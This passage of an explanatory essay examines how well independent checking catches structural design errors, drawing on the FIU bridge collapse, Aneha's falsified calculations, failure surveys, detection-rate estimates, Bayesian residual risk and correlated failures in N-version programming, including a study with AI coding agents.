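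Louis Berger's fee had fallen by 45% and its time by 30%, but the contract still promised the full review. The firm built one model of the finished bridge and calculated the forces in its members. It did not analyse the joints or any of the construction stages. Its engineer told NTSB he had suggested analysing the joints at the start, but that the budget and time "was not agreed upon with the designer". NTSB found no sign that anyone had changed the scope in writing. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the reviewer's explanation "disingenuous and unconscionable".

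Louis Berger could have refused the lower fee, or stated in its certificate that it had not checked the joints. Instead, its engineer signed and sealed letters certifying that an independent review had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. FDOT would have received much the same letter from a reviewer who had spent twice as long. If every review ends in the same certificate, a designer buying one can easily compare reviewers' prices but not the work they do.

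FIGG also had no financial reason to want a slow or difficult review. MCM eventually paid the fee, but FIGG chose the reviewer, negotiated the price and set the deadline. Louis Berger was independent in that it had taken no part in the design, but it relied on FIGG for the time and money for the review.

### A missing qualification and 37 other reviewers

For complex concrete bridges, FDOT accepted only firms with at least three engineers who each had five years' experience designing them. FDOT had turned down Louis Berger's 2013 application for this qualification, but because of a processing error, its website listed the firm as qualified. Louis Berger sent FIGG a printout of the page and confirmed by email that it had the qualification. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and FDOT did not check its own records when the certificates arrived.

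FDOT missed another chance to look closely at the peer reviewer. It let FIGG submit the nearly finished plans for the span without the reviewer's comments and FIGG's replies, which the manual required at that stage.

The bridge plans went to 37 reviewers at the university, the state, the county, FHWA and several consultants. FDOT called its part a "high-level review only", without calculations, and pointed out that it had required a peer review to check those. Even so, its staff came close to identifying the problem in June 2016, almost 21 months before the collapse, when they told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces at the joints through every phase of tightening the steel. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step. FDOT had marked its written comments "for information only" and never asked to see the calculation that would have resolved this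 one.

David Beck, an engineer who analysed the plans for the Miami Herald, thought that no single designer fully understood how the main span worked. He called the bridge a prime example of what goes wrong when many people are each involved a little. Landsberg thought that every organisation had assumed the bridge must be safe if the engineer of record said so. Having many reviewers doesn't make a review thorough if none of them has to check the joints.

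### The designer's defence

FIGG denied that its design caused the collapse. In a 344-page submission quoted by the Miami Herald, the firm blamed the surface under member 11, which the builders had left smooth. Roughening the hardened deck before casting the truss would have let the two layers grip each other better. FIGG's consultants, Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, built full-size copies of the joint with rough and smooth surfaces. Their tests showed that the missing roughening was "the fundamental cause of the collapse", according to a statement quoted by Construction Dive.

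FIGG was partly right about the surface, because the state's standard specifications required builders to roughen hardened concrete before casting against it, and NTSB agreed that nobody had deliberately done so here. However, FIGG's drawings specified a quarter-inch (6 mm) roughness at some other joints but omitted the note for this one.

The NTSB answered that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface. FHWA's calculation already used the friction factor for roughened concrete, 1.0, so better workmanship could not have raised the joint's capacity from 5,020 kN to the roughly 8,000 kN it needed.

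Both sides may be partly right. The tests address whether a rougher joint would have held the span that week, and the NTSB did not rule this out, writing only that the bridge "could have failed" anyway. But the design clearly lacked the safety margin it needed, which is what the code calculation checks. With a rougher surface, the bridge might have opened with a hidden error in the joint, much as the Hyatt walkways might have stood for decades on their original rods.

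In 2021 the federal government barred FIGG from federally funded projects until 2029, according to the Tampa Free Press. FHWA later proposed also banning the firm's owner and affiliated companies, and they sued to stop it. ENR reports that FIGG and Louis Berger declined to comment on NTSB's final report.

### What changed in the review rules

The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if Florida's manual had required a qualified peer reviewer to check the forces at every joint. It recommended adding this requirement for complex bridges. It also recommended that reviewers submit the state's letter of qualification before certifying a design, and that FIGG ask for the letter before hiring a reviewer.

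A Florida law of July 2019 requires FDOT to review the plans of any transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it. This review is against the department's design standards, which could involve much less than new calculations. FDOT also drafted rules that would let it reject designs and assign its own structural engineers to projects run by local bodies. In a statement quoted in AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*, the department said it was already making changes.

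None of the NTSB's recommendations changes who hires the reviewer or who sets the fee. A future designer could still choose the cheapest qualified firm and give it seven weeks. But the joints would be on the list of things to check, so a reviewer who left them out would find it harder to claim that they were outside the scope of the review.

### The Quebec Bridge and a consultant's standing

An engineer's reputation can prevent outside review altogether. Theodore Cooper of New York was one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America when he became consulting engineer for a railway bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec City. On his advice, the builders lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet (549 metres), which would have made it the longest of its kind in the world. He also allowed higher stresses in the steel than usual.

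In 1903 an engineer in Canada's railway department questioned those stresses, and the department proposed hiring its own consultant to review them. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate. The government backed down and left him with the final say. He never visited the bridge after its steelwork began to go up.

The designers at the Phoenix Bridge Company had greatly underestimated the steel's weight in their calculations, and did not revise the estimate when the span was lengthened. By the time the error was discovered, much of the steel was ready, and Cooper accepted the higher stresses. In August 1907 the site inspector found that some of the main compression members were bending, and travelled to New York to tell him. Cooper telegraphed the company to put no more load on the bridge. Work continued, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 men.

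An outside reviewer would very probably have recalculated the bridge's weight, since that was its largest load. At Tacoma Narrows three decades later, the state did ask for a review of Moisseiff's design, but the reviewers deferred to him.

### Aneha's false earthquake calculations

In November 2005 Japan's construction ministry revealed that Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect, had been falsifying structural calculations for apartment blocks and hotels. KHL's *Architect faked results* reports that he had worked on more than 200 buildings, and that engineers ordered the demolition of 13 of the first 14 they examined. Seven hotels closed, and residents had to leave their apartment blocks.

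Aneha used a government-approved program that calculated whether a building could withstand an earthquake. He set the earthquake force far too low, so that a building with too little steel passed. He then combined those results with pages from another run that showed the correct force. A checker who looked at the force on the first pages and the result on the last would have seen a normal, successful calculation.

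At the time, Japanese law required a single check before construction, in which a local official or, since 1999, a licensed private company had to confirm that the plans met the building code. The private companies competed for customers, who wanted quick approval. When a designer used an approved program, the checker could skip many of the intermediate calculations. Local officials also passed some of Aneha's designs, so private checking was not solely to blame.

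Rerunning the program with the inputs on the first pages would have exposed the fraud at once, but would not have caught the honest mistake at Hartford. To catch both, a reviewer has to rerun the designer's calculation and also make a separate one from the drawings.

Aneha told parliament that Kimura Construction had threatened to take its work elsewhere unless he cut the amount of steel. KHL reports that a Kimura spokesman admitted the company had pressed Aneha to reduce costs, but said it had relied on his expertise and had not suspected anything illegal. The low amount of steel was itself a warning, since anyone could have compared it with the amount in similar buildings. The builders saw this most clearly, but they were also saving money from it.

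In 2007 Japan added a second check for buildings above certain sizes, such as concrete buildings taller than 20 metres. A separate designated body must now review their structural calculations before the permit is issued. Designers and checkers struggled with the new procedure at first, and housing starts in September 2007 were more than 40% lower than a year earlier.

### Forged seals and the Bangkok tower

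A forged signature can defeat a review more simply, because the engineer it names may never have seen the design. In 2014 the owner of Clear Span, a Pennsylvania supplier of metal forms for bridge decks, pleaded guilty to fraud. He had repeatedly copied real engineers' seals and signatures onto bridge plans without their knowledge, according to DOT OIG's *Pennsylvania Owner and Firm Suspended For Wire Fraud*. DOT OIG's *Pennsylvania Bridge Engineering Firm and Vice President Debarred For Three Years* reports the penalty. The contractors who received the plans could have discovered the forgery by phoning the engineer named on the seal.

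A much larger case in Thailand includes a similar allegation. On 28 March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar, about 1,000 km away, brought down an unfinished 30-storey tower in Bangkok that was to house Thailand's State Audit Office. It was the only tower in the city to collapse. The collapse killed 95 people, according to a timeline of the project by the public broadcaster Thai PBS (2026).

In June 2025 the Thai government announced that investigators had found faults in both the design and the construction, especially in the concrete walls around the lifts and stairs. Such a tower relies mainly on these walls to keep it from swaying too far. An engineer named in the project's papers had already told investigators that someone had forged his signature. Thai PBS reports that the investigation file lists a joint venture called PKW as the construction supervisor, which should have caught departures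 from the approved design.

No court has yet ruled on the design, the concrete or the signature. In July 2026 two defendant companies asked the criminal court to have concrete from the building tested in Switzerland, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The court had already refused one such request.

On 18 November 2026, a court convicted a Chinese executive and several Thai shareholders of a separate offence, operating a business illegally, according to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted in a case* (2026). Caixin's *泰国审计署大楼倒塌案再有进展 中铁经理被判入狱三年* (2026) adds that the executive's construction company had used Thai citizens to hold shares on its behalf, and that he received three years in prison.

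Prosecutors were still calling witnesses about the collapse in late November, according to the Thai business news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026). The audit office now plans to renovate its existing offices instead, and says nobody connected with the collapsed tower will supervise the work. So far, there is stronger evidence that the building was dangerous than there is about how its reviewers missed the danger.

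### Who must check, and who chooses the checker

Countries differ in which structures need an outside check and in how the checker gets the job.

| Where | Who must check | How the checker gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, most larger structures | An engineer licensed by the state to check designs | The building authority or the owner appoints the engineer, usually at a fee from an official scale |
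| Britain, the most complex highway structures | A different organisation from the designer | The highway authority has to accept the choice |
| Japan since 2007, larger buildings | A designated body, in addition to the one that issues the permit | The building's owner pays a set fee |
| Florida in 2016, complex bridges | An outside firm qualified by the state | The designer hired the firm and negotiated the fee |

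The German system most directly addresses what went wrong in Miami. A checking engineer reviews the calculations, often by making new ones, and usually inspects the structure during construction. The fee depends mainly on the cost and difficulty of the structure, so a designer cannot save money by choosing a checker who does less. The details vary among the 16 German states, and small houses are generally exempt.

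Britain tightened its rules after several steel box girder bridges collapsed during construction. One fell at Milford Haven in Wales in June 1970, killing four people, and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne fell that October, killing 35. The same British firm had designed both. A government committee under Alec Merrison called for independent checks of both the design and the builder's method of erecting the bridge. At FIU, a check of the erection method would have covered the weeks when the span stood alone.

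British highway authorities still require a separate organisation to check the most complex structures, but no equivalent rule covers ordinary buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, created a stricter framework for high-risk residential buildings, as IStructE's *Building Safety Act* explains. Under the Act, a regulator must approve these buildings before work starts, but no independent engineer has to redo the structural calculations.

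American rules vary by state, city and type of structure. New York City requires a structural peer review for its tallest and largest buildings. Connecticut, where the Hartford roof fell, has required an independent structural review of large buildings since the late 1980s, after 28 workers died in the collapse of an unfinished apartment building in Bridgeport. In many other places, construction can go ahead once a permit official approves the design, and that official may not check any calculations.

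### Whether required checks prevent collapses

There is little direct evidence that any of these systems lowers the number of failures. Collapses caused by design errors are so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to see. Suppose a country had ten such collapses in the decade before it introduced a compulsory check and five in the decade after. If the risk had not changed, five or fewer of the 15 collapses would still fall in the second decade by chance about 15% of the time.

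Other changes also tend to accompany a new checking rule. Britain has had no similar run of box girder collapses since the early 1970s, but the Merrison committee also introduced new design rules for these bridges, and engineers in the field had learned of the danger. Comparing countries is no easier, because Germany and the United States differ in their codes, training, contracts and weather as well as in who checks designs.

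Individual cases can suggest what a check needs, but not how much difference it makes. The roof of an ice rink in the Bavarian town of Bad Reichenhall collapsed under snow in January 2006, killing 15 people. Investigators found errors in the original calculations and no sign that a checking engineer had approved them, although the German system was meant to ensure such approval. The case supports checking, since a competent checker might have found the errors, but it also shows that a national rule does not guarantee that the check happens.

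Lawrence argues that it is probably much more important to have a design team that has a broad range of skills, keeps questioning its own work and seeks outside advice. This is an experienced engineer's opinion, and it is as hard to test as the value of a compulsory check.

I would still choose the German arrangement over Florida's for an unusual structure, because the case for it doesn't depend on collapse statistics. Louis Berger's engineer knew that the joints needed checking, and a fixed fee with enough time would have removed his stated reason for leaving them out. An owner can get much the same arrangement without a new law by hiring the reviewer directly, agreeing on the fee before the designer is involved, and asking for a list of the joints and construction stages that the reviewer has calculated.

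## How often checking misses serious errors

An owner who hires a reviewer directly and agrees on a fair fee still needs to know how many serious errors the reviewer is likely to find. Famous collapses can't be used to estimate this, because the checks failed in every one of them. No one publishes a report when a colleague spots an error, such as a missing load, and the designer corrects it.

### Four different rates

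Suppose a city's checker receives 1,000 designs in a year, and 50 of them contain a serious error. Suppose also that one in ten of the errors the checker misses eventually causes a collapse. The table compares a good checker, who finds 40 of the 50 errors, with a poor one, who finds 10.

| | Good checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that contain a serious error | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
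| Errors that the check misses | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Structures that fail | 1 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Failures that had passed the check | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The last row is 100% for both checkers. It would still be 100% if a checker found 49 of the errors and the remaining one caused a collapse. A list of disasters gives only this rate. Calculating the miss rate in the second row also requires the number of errors the checker caught, and caught errors leave no public record. In practice, the last rate falls below 100% mainly because some structures fail without having had a particular check, as the Hartford roof did without a peer review.

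*Structural Safety* (Terwel, 2014), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses an event tree to separate the probability that an error remains after checking from the probability that the structure then fails. The tree follows a suggestion in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (Ellingwood, 1987) that such models should count the errors that checkers find and correct as well as those that cause damage.

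Structures rarely fail. Ren cites an estimate that a building's chance of collapsing is below 1 in 100,000 a year, which comes to less than 1 in 2,000 over fifty years. But real structures are often stronger than the calculations suggest, and many crack or sag visibly before they become dangerous, which gives people time to leave or to repair them. The low collapse rate therefore doesn't show that designs contain few errors.

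### What failure surveys count

The best-known survey, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976), covers 800 failures from the files of insurance companies. Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014). But they made that judgement with hindsight, and insurers' files leave out the errors that never cost anyone money, including those that checkers caught.

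Surveys of this kind agree that people cause most failures. Terwel and colleagues put the share at about 90% in the Netherlands, and a 2023 review by Ren and two co-authors gives a range of 60 to 90% across many studies. These percentages can't be turned into a miss rate either, because they depend on how rare other kinds of failure are as well as on how many errors checking misses.

The surveys agree much less about where the errors arise. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections, covering 741 cases over roughly twenty years.

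| Where the cases came from | Cases | Share with damage | Main cause arose in design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in a construction newspaper | 401 | Over 90% | 15% |
| Awards in construction disputes | 151 | Over 90% | 26% |
| Confidential reports by people in the industry | 189 | 16% | 61% |

The three collections describe the same industry in the same country, but they draw on different sources. Newspapers write about collapses, and firms go to arbitration over damage. More than 80% of the confidential reports came from local building control officers and structural engineers, who see drawings before anyone builds from them, so design errors dominate those reports.

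Collections of reported errors don't measure how well checking works, because an engineer asked to recall errors tends to remember a cracked slab and forget a wrong number that a colleague corrected. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) collected 275 errors from consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. About half had originated in the design, yet the respondents had found only 11 of the 275 before construction. About three-quarters came to light through collapse (39 cases) or through signs such as cracks, leaks and settlement (172 cases). Treated as a detection rate, these figures would mean that design checks find about 4% of all errors, or 8% of those made in design. The Dutch confidential reports would make checking look much better, since people had discovered 27% of those errors during the design phase.

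All these collections are small compared with the number of mistakes people make. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, most of which presumably do no harm. At that rate, the industry would have made about 400,000 in twenty years, and the three databases contain fewer than one in 500 of them.

Engineers have reasons not to publicize failures. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) draws on forty years of practice and interviews with senior engineers to describe 32 failures and near misses whose technical details had never been published. Contractors caused about 60% of them and designers about 40%, but the three that could have done the most harm were all design errors. One involved a large curved bridge and another a school staircase. Contemporary theory could explain every case. Duckenfield chose the 32 from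 a longer list for their good technical detail and interesting lessons, so the percentages don't describe Irish practice as a whole.

Failures also need to be compared with structures that did not fail. In the Dutch newspaper cases, only about 15% of the designs were unusual. Terwel and colleagues correctly conclude that a design does not have to be complex to fail, but this does not show that unusual designs are safe. If only 5% of all structures are unusual, they fail more than three times as often as ordinary ones. Similarly, knowing that half of all failed buildings had an independent check does not show how well checking works unless we also know what share of sound buildings had one.

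Lists of failures also omit design errors that have not yet caused a collapse, which can take decades. Champlain Towers South, a block of flats built in 1981 in Surfside, Florida, partly collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. Federal investigators at NIST reported in 2023 that the design of its pool deck had not met the building code in force at the time and that many parts of the deck were far too weak. Anyone counting failures in 2020 would have counted the building as a success. The I-35W bridge also stood for 40 years with its undersized plates. Recent collapses can therefore reflect how offices checked designs two generations ago, and many of the errors that checkers miss today will not appear on any list until the 2050s or later.

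### Experiments and models of checking

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying designers and checkers directly, but very few have done so. *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* (Melchers, 1989) describes a research programme that collected basic data on the errors engineers make in typical design tasks. A companion paper, *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989), reports surveys of self-checking, detailed independent checking and overview checking (a broader look at whether a design makes sense). Stewart and Melchers fitted mathematical models in which the chance of finding an error depends on its size, the time available and the checker's experience. They described the data as limited and the results as preliminary.

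Ren and co-authors found that the subject attracted little research in the 2000s, and that researchers have since moved from modelling errors to identifying their causes.

One early model that they describe, by Kupfer and Rackwitz, makes detection depend on checking time alone. In its simplest form, a check lasting *t* hours finds this share of the errors:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here *T* is a constant that is larger when errors are harder to find. In each extra hour, reviewers find the same fraction of the remaining errors. If they find half the errors in 20 hours, they find 75% in 40 hours and 88% in 60 hours.

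The formula captures the falling return on checking time, but it can mislead. Suppose that ten weeks of work on the Florida International University bridge would have found 90% of serious errors. By this formula, the seven weeks that Louis Berger had would have found 80%. But the firm left the joints out of its check, so it had almost no chance of finding an error there. More time also doesn't help if the checker shares the designer's misunderstanding.

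#### A simulated design office

Simulation is another way to get numbers. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, modelled how an engineer designs a concrete beam in an office building. For each design task, the computer draws a random number to decide whether the engineer makes an error. If so, it multiplies the correct result by a random factor and passes the wrong value on to the next task. It then compares the finished beam's strength with random loads, and repeats the process thousands of times.

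The results depend on the error probabilities the researchers assumed. For a calculation, the chance of an error is about 1 in 39,000 when the work is purely routine, 1 in 1,300 when the engineer follows known rules, and 1 in 50 when the engineer has to reason out something unfamiliar. A design contains many tasks, and an engineer who does 50 calculations has a 64% chance of making at least one error at the highest rate, 4% at the middle one and about 0.1% at the lowest. De Haan and colleagues took the probabilities from a method meant for people who operate equipment, then halved them after a comparison with experiments on design tasks.

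Without any checking, 78% of the simulated designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and adding a supervisor raised it to 89%. So the supervisor removed only 4 of the 15 percentage points of faulty designs that were left, or about 27%. The effect on safety was much larger:

| Simulated failures per 1,000 | Self-checking only | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, experienced designer | 1.1 | 0.3 |
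| Frame, inexperienced designer | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Single beam, experienced designer | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Single beam, inexperienced designer | 5.4 | 1.1 |

In the model, supervision cut failures by a factor of 3 to 5. If nearly all of these failures came from errors, the supervisor stopped about 70 to 80% of the dangerous errors. An earlier version of the model, in de Haan's *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), gave a factor of 2.4 to 4.0, which would mean 58 to 75%.

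The supervisor did so much better against dangerous errors because of how the model represents a check. The simulated designer or supervisor sends work back if the result falls outside the range they consider realistic, and this catches large errors most readily. After two attempts the process continues even if the value is still wrong. This reasonably represents an experienced engineer glancing at a beam and thinking it looks thin. But the simulated engineer always does every task, even if badly, so the model leaves out errors like those at the Hyatt and on the I-35W bridge, where nobody did the calculation.

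De Haan and colleagues consider the error probabilities in their model quite subjective, and write that it can only compare design processes, not predict how often real beams fail. The 70 to 80% figure therefore follows from their assumptions. It shows that the detection rate for serious errors can be much higher than the rate for all errors, but data from real buildings would be needed to establish whether it is.

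### Buildings that nobody chose because they failed

After the Aneha scandal broke in 2005, Japan's construction ministry arranged checks on a sample of 389 existing condominium buildings and published the final results in March 2009. In June 2007, the ministry reported a second survey, which covered 103 buildings that designated inspection agencies had approved.

| | Sample of 389 | Sample of 103 |
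|---|---|---|
| No problem found | 330 | 77 |
| Errors, but strong enough for earthquakes | 53 | 25 |
| Errors, and too weak | 4 | 1 |
| Falsified or probably falsified, but strong enough | 1 | 0 |
| Falsified or probably falsified, and too weak | 1 | 0 |

About 15% of the buildings in the larger sample and 25% in the smaller one had faults that remained after official approval. Most of these faults did not affect whether the building was strong enough. Five buildings in the larger sample were too weak, one of them because of a fault in construction. That leaves four weak designs out of 389, or about 1%. The smaller sample had one weak building out of 103, also about 1%.

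This is probably the most useful number in the literature for someone who has to trust an approved design, but it is imprecise. With only four cases, the true share could plausibly be anything from 0.3% to 2.6%, even if the sample was representative. Serious faults also seem to be far more common than collapses. If 1 in 100 buildings is seriously weak and fewer than 1 in 2,000 collapse over fifty years, there are at least twenty seriously weak buildings for every one that collapses. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different countries, and a building too weak for a strong earthquake may stand for a century without experiencing one.

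The 1% still isn't a miss rate, because nobody counted the errors that officials had spotted and sent back to the designers. The table is consistent with a detection rate of 90%, if officials caught nine serious errors for each one they let through, or of 10%, if they caught one for every nine they let through.

#### A desk check with a known outcome

One part of the larger survey comes closer to measuring how often checking detects errors. Before local authorities settled the cases, the Japan Building Disaster Prevention Association reviewed the documents for all 389 buildings, looking for drawings that did not match the calculations and structural models that seemed unnatural. It raised queries about 40 of them. By November 2007, the ministry could compare these queries with the authorities' findings.

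| | Queried (40) | Not queried (349) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or falsification, too weak | 4 | 0 |
| Errors or falsification, strong enough | 17 | 33 |
| No problem | 14 | 316 |
| Still under investigation | 5 | 0 |

The desk check had picked out 21 of the 54 faulty buildings, or 39%, including all four of the dangerous ones. In the Dutch simulation, too, serious errors were much easier to find than minor ones. However, 14 of the 40 queries were about sound buildings.

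Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a check that finds only half of all serious errors would still do that about once in sixteen tries. The authorities may also have looked hardest at the buildings with queries against them. If so, both checks could have missed weak buildings among the other 349, and the table would not show them. The association was also reading these documents just after a national scandal over faked calculations, so it was probably more suspicious than an official handling routine applications would have been.

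#### Who re-checks, and how

In March 2006 the ministry also asked developers what they had found in their own re-checks. It sent 3,892 forms through eight trade associations and received 363 replies, 234 of them from firms that were re-checking condominiums they had sold. The table compares re-checks by the developer or original designer with re-checks by a third party, leaving out buildings whose re-check was unfinished.

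| Who re-checked | How | Buildings | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or original designer | Compared the documents | 7,184 | 0 |
| Developer or original designer | Also redid the calculations | 694 | 0 |
| Third party | Compared the documents | 3,621 | 1 |
| Third party | Also redid the calculations | 418 | 4 |

Third parties who redid the calculations found a weak building about once in a hundred, much the same rate as in the ministry's samples. Developers and designers who redid their own calculations found none in 694 buildings. If both groups had been equally good at finding problems and had checked similar buildings, the chance of third parties finding all four weak ones would have been only about 2%. Third parties may have been better at finding problems, but owners may also have brought in outsiders for the buildings that worried them most, and developers that found weak buildings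 in their own portfolios had an obvious reason not to report them.

The difference between methods is even larger. Third parties found weak buildings about 35 times as often when they redid the calculations as when they only compared documents. If the two groups of buildings were equally sound, comparing documents found roughly 3% of the weak buildings that recalculation would have found. They probably weren't, since a full recalculation is expensive and owners would tend to pay for it where they already had doubts. But even if weak buildings were ten times as common in the recalculated group, comparing documents would have found less than a third of those that recalculation would have found.

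That result is hard to reconcile with the desk check, which also worked from documents and found every known dangerous building. The most likely explanation is that the association was looking for signs of a bad model, whereas a firm hired to confirm that a building is safe may stop once the drawings and the calculations agree.

A case from Japan's public housing agency shows that recalculating a design can miss serious errors when the seller of the building does it. The Urban Renaissance Agency (2006) says it had lost the original calculations for two blocks of flats it had sold. In 2003 it twice gave the owners new calculations and reported no structural problem apart from a foundation flaw it had already made public. The Japan Structural Consultants Association then did its own calculation from the surviving drawings and found that parts of one block had only 71% or 83% of the required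 earthquake strength, depending on which of the agency's usual margins it applied. With no such margin, the weakest part just reached 100%. The agency accepted that its recalculations contained errors and poor engineering judgements.

### A range for the detection rate

A defensible estimate is that an outside checker who follows the calculations through and is looking for trouble detects 40 to 90% of serious errors. The Japanese desk check would have been unlikely to find all four weak buildings if its true detection rate were much below half, but the lower end of the range allows for weak buildings that everyone missed. The simulated supervisor's detection rate also falls inside the range. Nothing in the record justifies an estimate above 90%, and several competent firms sometimes passed the same flawed design, which is a reason not to go higher.

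The developers' results are compatible with a detection rate close to zero when designers re-check their own work, or when an outsider only confirms that the documents agree. Anyone relying on such a check should not assume that it finds even 40% of serious errors. The rate for the ordinary in-house review that Crocker and Eatherton describe is probably between those two figures. That review may catch most errors in the parts the reviewer looks at but few in connections.

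This is weak evidence for a profession that relies so heavily on checking. The lower end of the range rests mostly on four buildings in one country, and the upper end is a judgement. To show with 95% confidence that a check finds at least 90% of serious errors, researchers would need a sample of 29 such errors, and the checkers would have to find them all. If one design in twenty contained a serious error, the researchers would need about 580 designs, and would have to re-examine each one more thoroughly to learn what the check had missed.

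A cheaper test would be to plant known errors in real designs and have working engineers check them with their usual hours and deadlines. The engineers should not know which designs contain errors, or they will look harder than they do at work. The planted errors should include missing calculations as well as wrong ones. Missing calculations are harder to catch than wrong numbers on the page, because a reviewer has to think of the calculation before noticing that it isn't there.

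## Calculating what a passed review shows

To judge an approved design, an owner needs to know both the reviewer's detection rate and how often designs contain a serious error before anyone checks them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the two.

### From error rate to residual hazard

Suppose 10% of designs contain a serious error, and a reviewer finds 70% of those errors. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 contain an error. The reviewer finds 70 of these and misses 30. If the reviewer raises no false alarms, all 900 sound designs pass too, which makes 930 passes:

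30 ÷ 930 = 3.2%

This is the residual hazard, the probability that a design contains a serious error although it has passed review. For any error rate *p* and detection rate *d*, it is

residual hazard = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top line is the share of all designs that contain an error and pass anyway. The bottom line is the share that pass.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the review, the odds of an error are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by the miss rate, 0.3, which gives 1 to 30, so 1 in 31 designs that pass has an error.

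The formula leaves out mistaken rejections and resubmitted designs, but including them changes the answer very little. If the reviewer also rejected 5% of the sound designs by mistake, the residual hazard would rise to 3.4%. If the designers instead corrected the 70 rejected faulty designs and resubmitted them, it would be 3.0%, because all 1,000 designs would pass and 30 would still contain errors.

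An error rate of 10% is probably too high for ordinary buildings. About 1% of the approved Japanese condominiums had designs that were too weak. If officials there had found between 40% and 90% of serious errors, the error rate before review would have been between 2% and 9%.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer who also finds 70% of errors, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, would find 21 of the remaining 30. That leaves 9 errors among 909 approved designs, a residual hazard of 1.0%.

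Now suppose that a fifth of all errors are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because both learned the same theory, as at Tacoma Narrows. Each reviewer still finds 70 errors out of 100, but all 70 come from the 80 visible ones. The first reviewer misses the 20 invisible errors and 10 visible ones. The second finds nearly 9 of those 10 and none of the 20. About 21 errors remain, and the residual hazard is 2.3%.

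| Number of reviewers | Independent | With a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

With the blind spot, the third reviewer makes almost no difference. Adding more reviewers who share it can't bring the hazard below 2.2%, because they would all miss the same 20 errors. A weaker reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's would do more good. Someone who found only half of all errors, including the kind the others can't see, would cut the 30 remaining errors to 15 and the hazard to 1.6%.

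Reviewers can miss the same errors even without a complete blind spot. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The same applies to design errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, and any reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each one, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 45%. The average is still 70%. But the errors the first reviewer misses are mostly hard ones, so the second finds only about half of them, and the hazard after two reviews is 1.7% instead of 1.0%.

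*Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, by Nessim and Jordaan, replaces the assumption that checks are independent with a weaker one that allows for uncertainty about the detection rate. Under that assumption, if one check misses an error, that is a reason to expect less of the next check.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known evidence that people who work separately make the same mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Predictions of very high reliability from this method depend on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

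Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

The individual programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that redid the calculation.

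About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

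Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent the method, and several of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, 82 faults were removed before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, though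 they claimed only that independence had failed for the one problem they studied.

Extra versions were still useful. When the programs voted in groups of three, the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though different companies' systems wrote them in different programming languages. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

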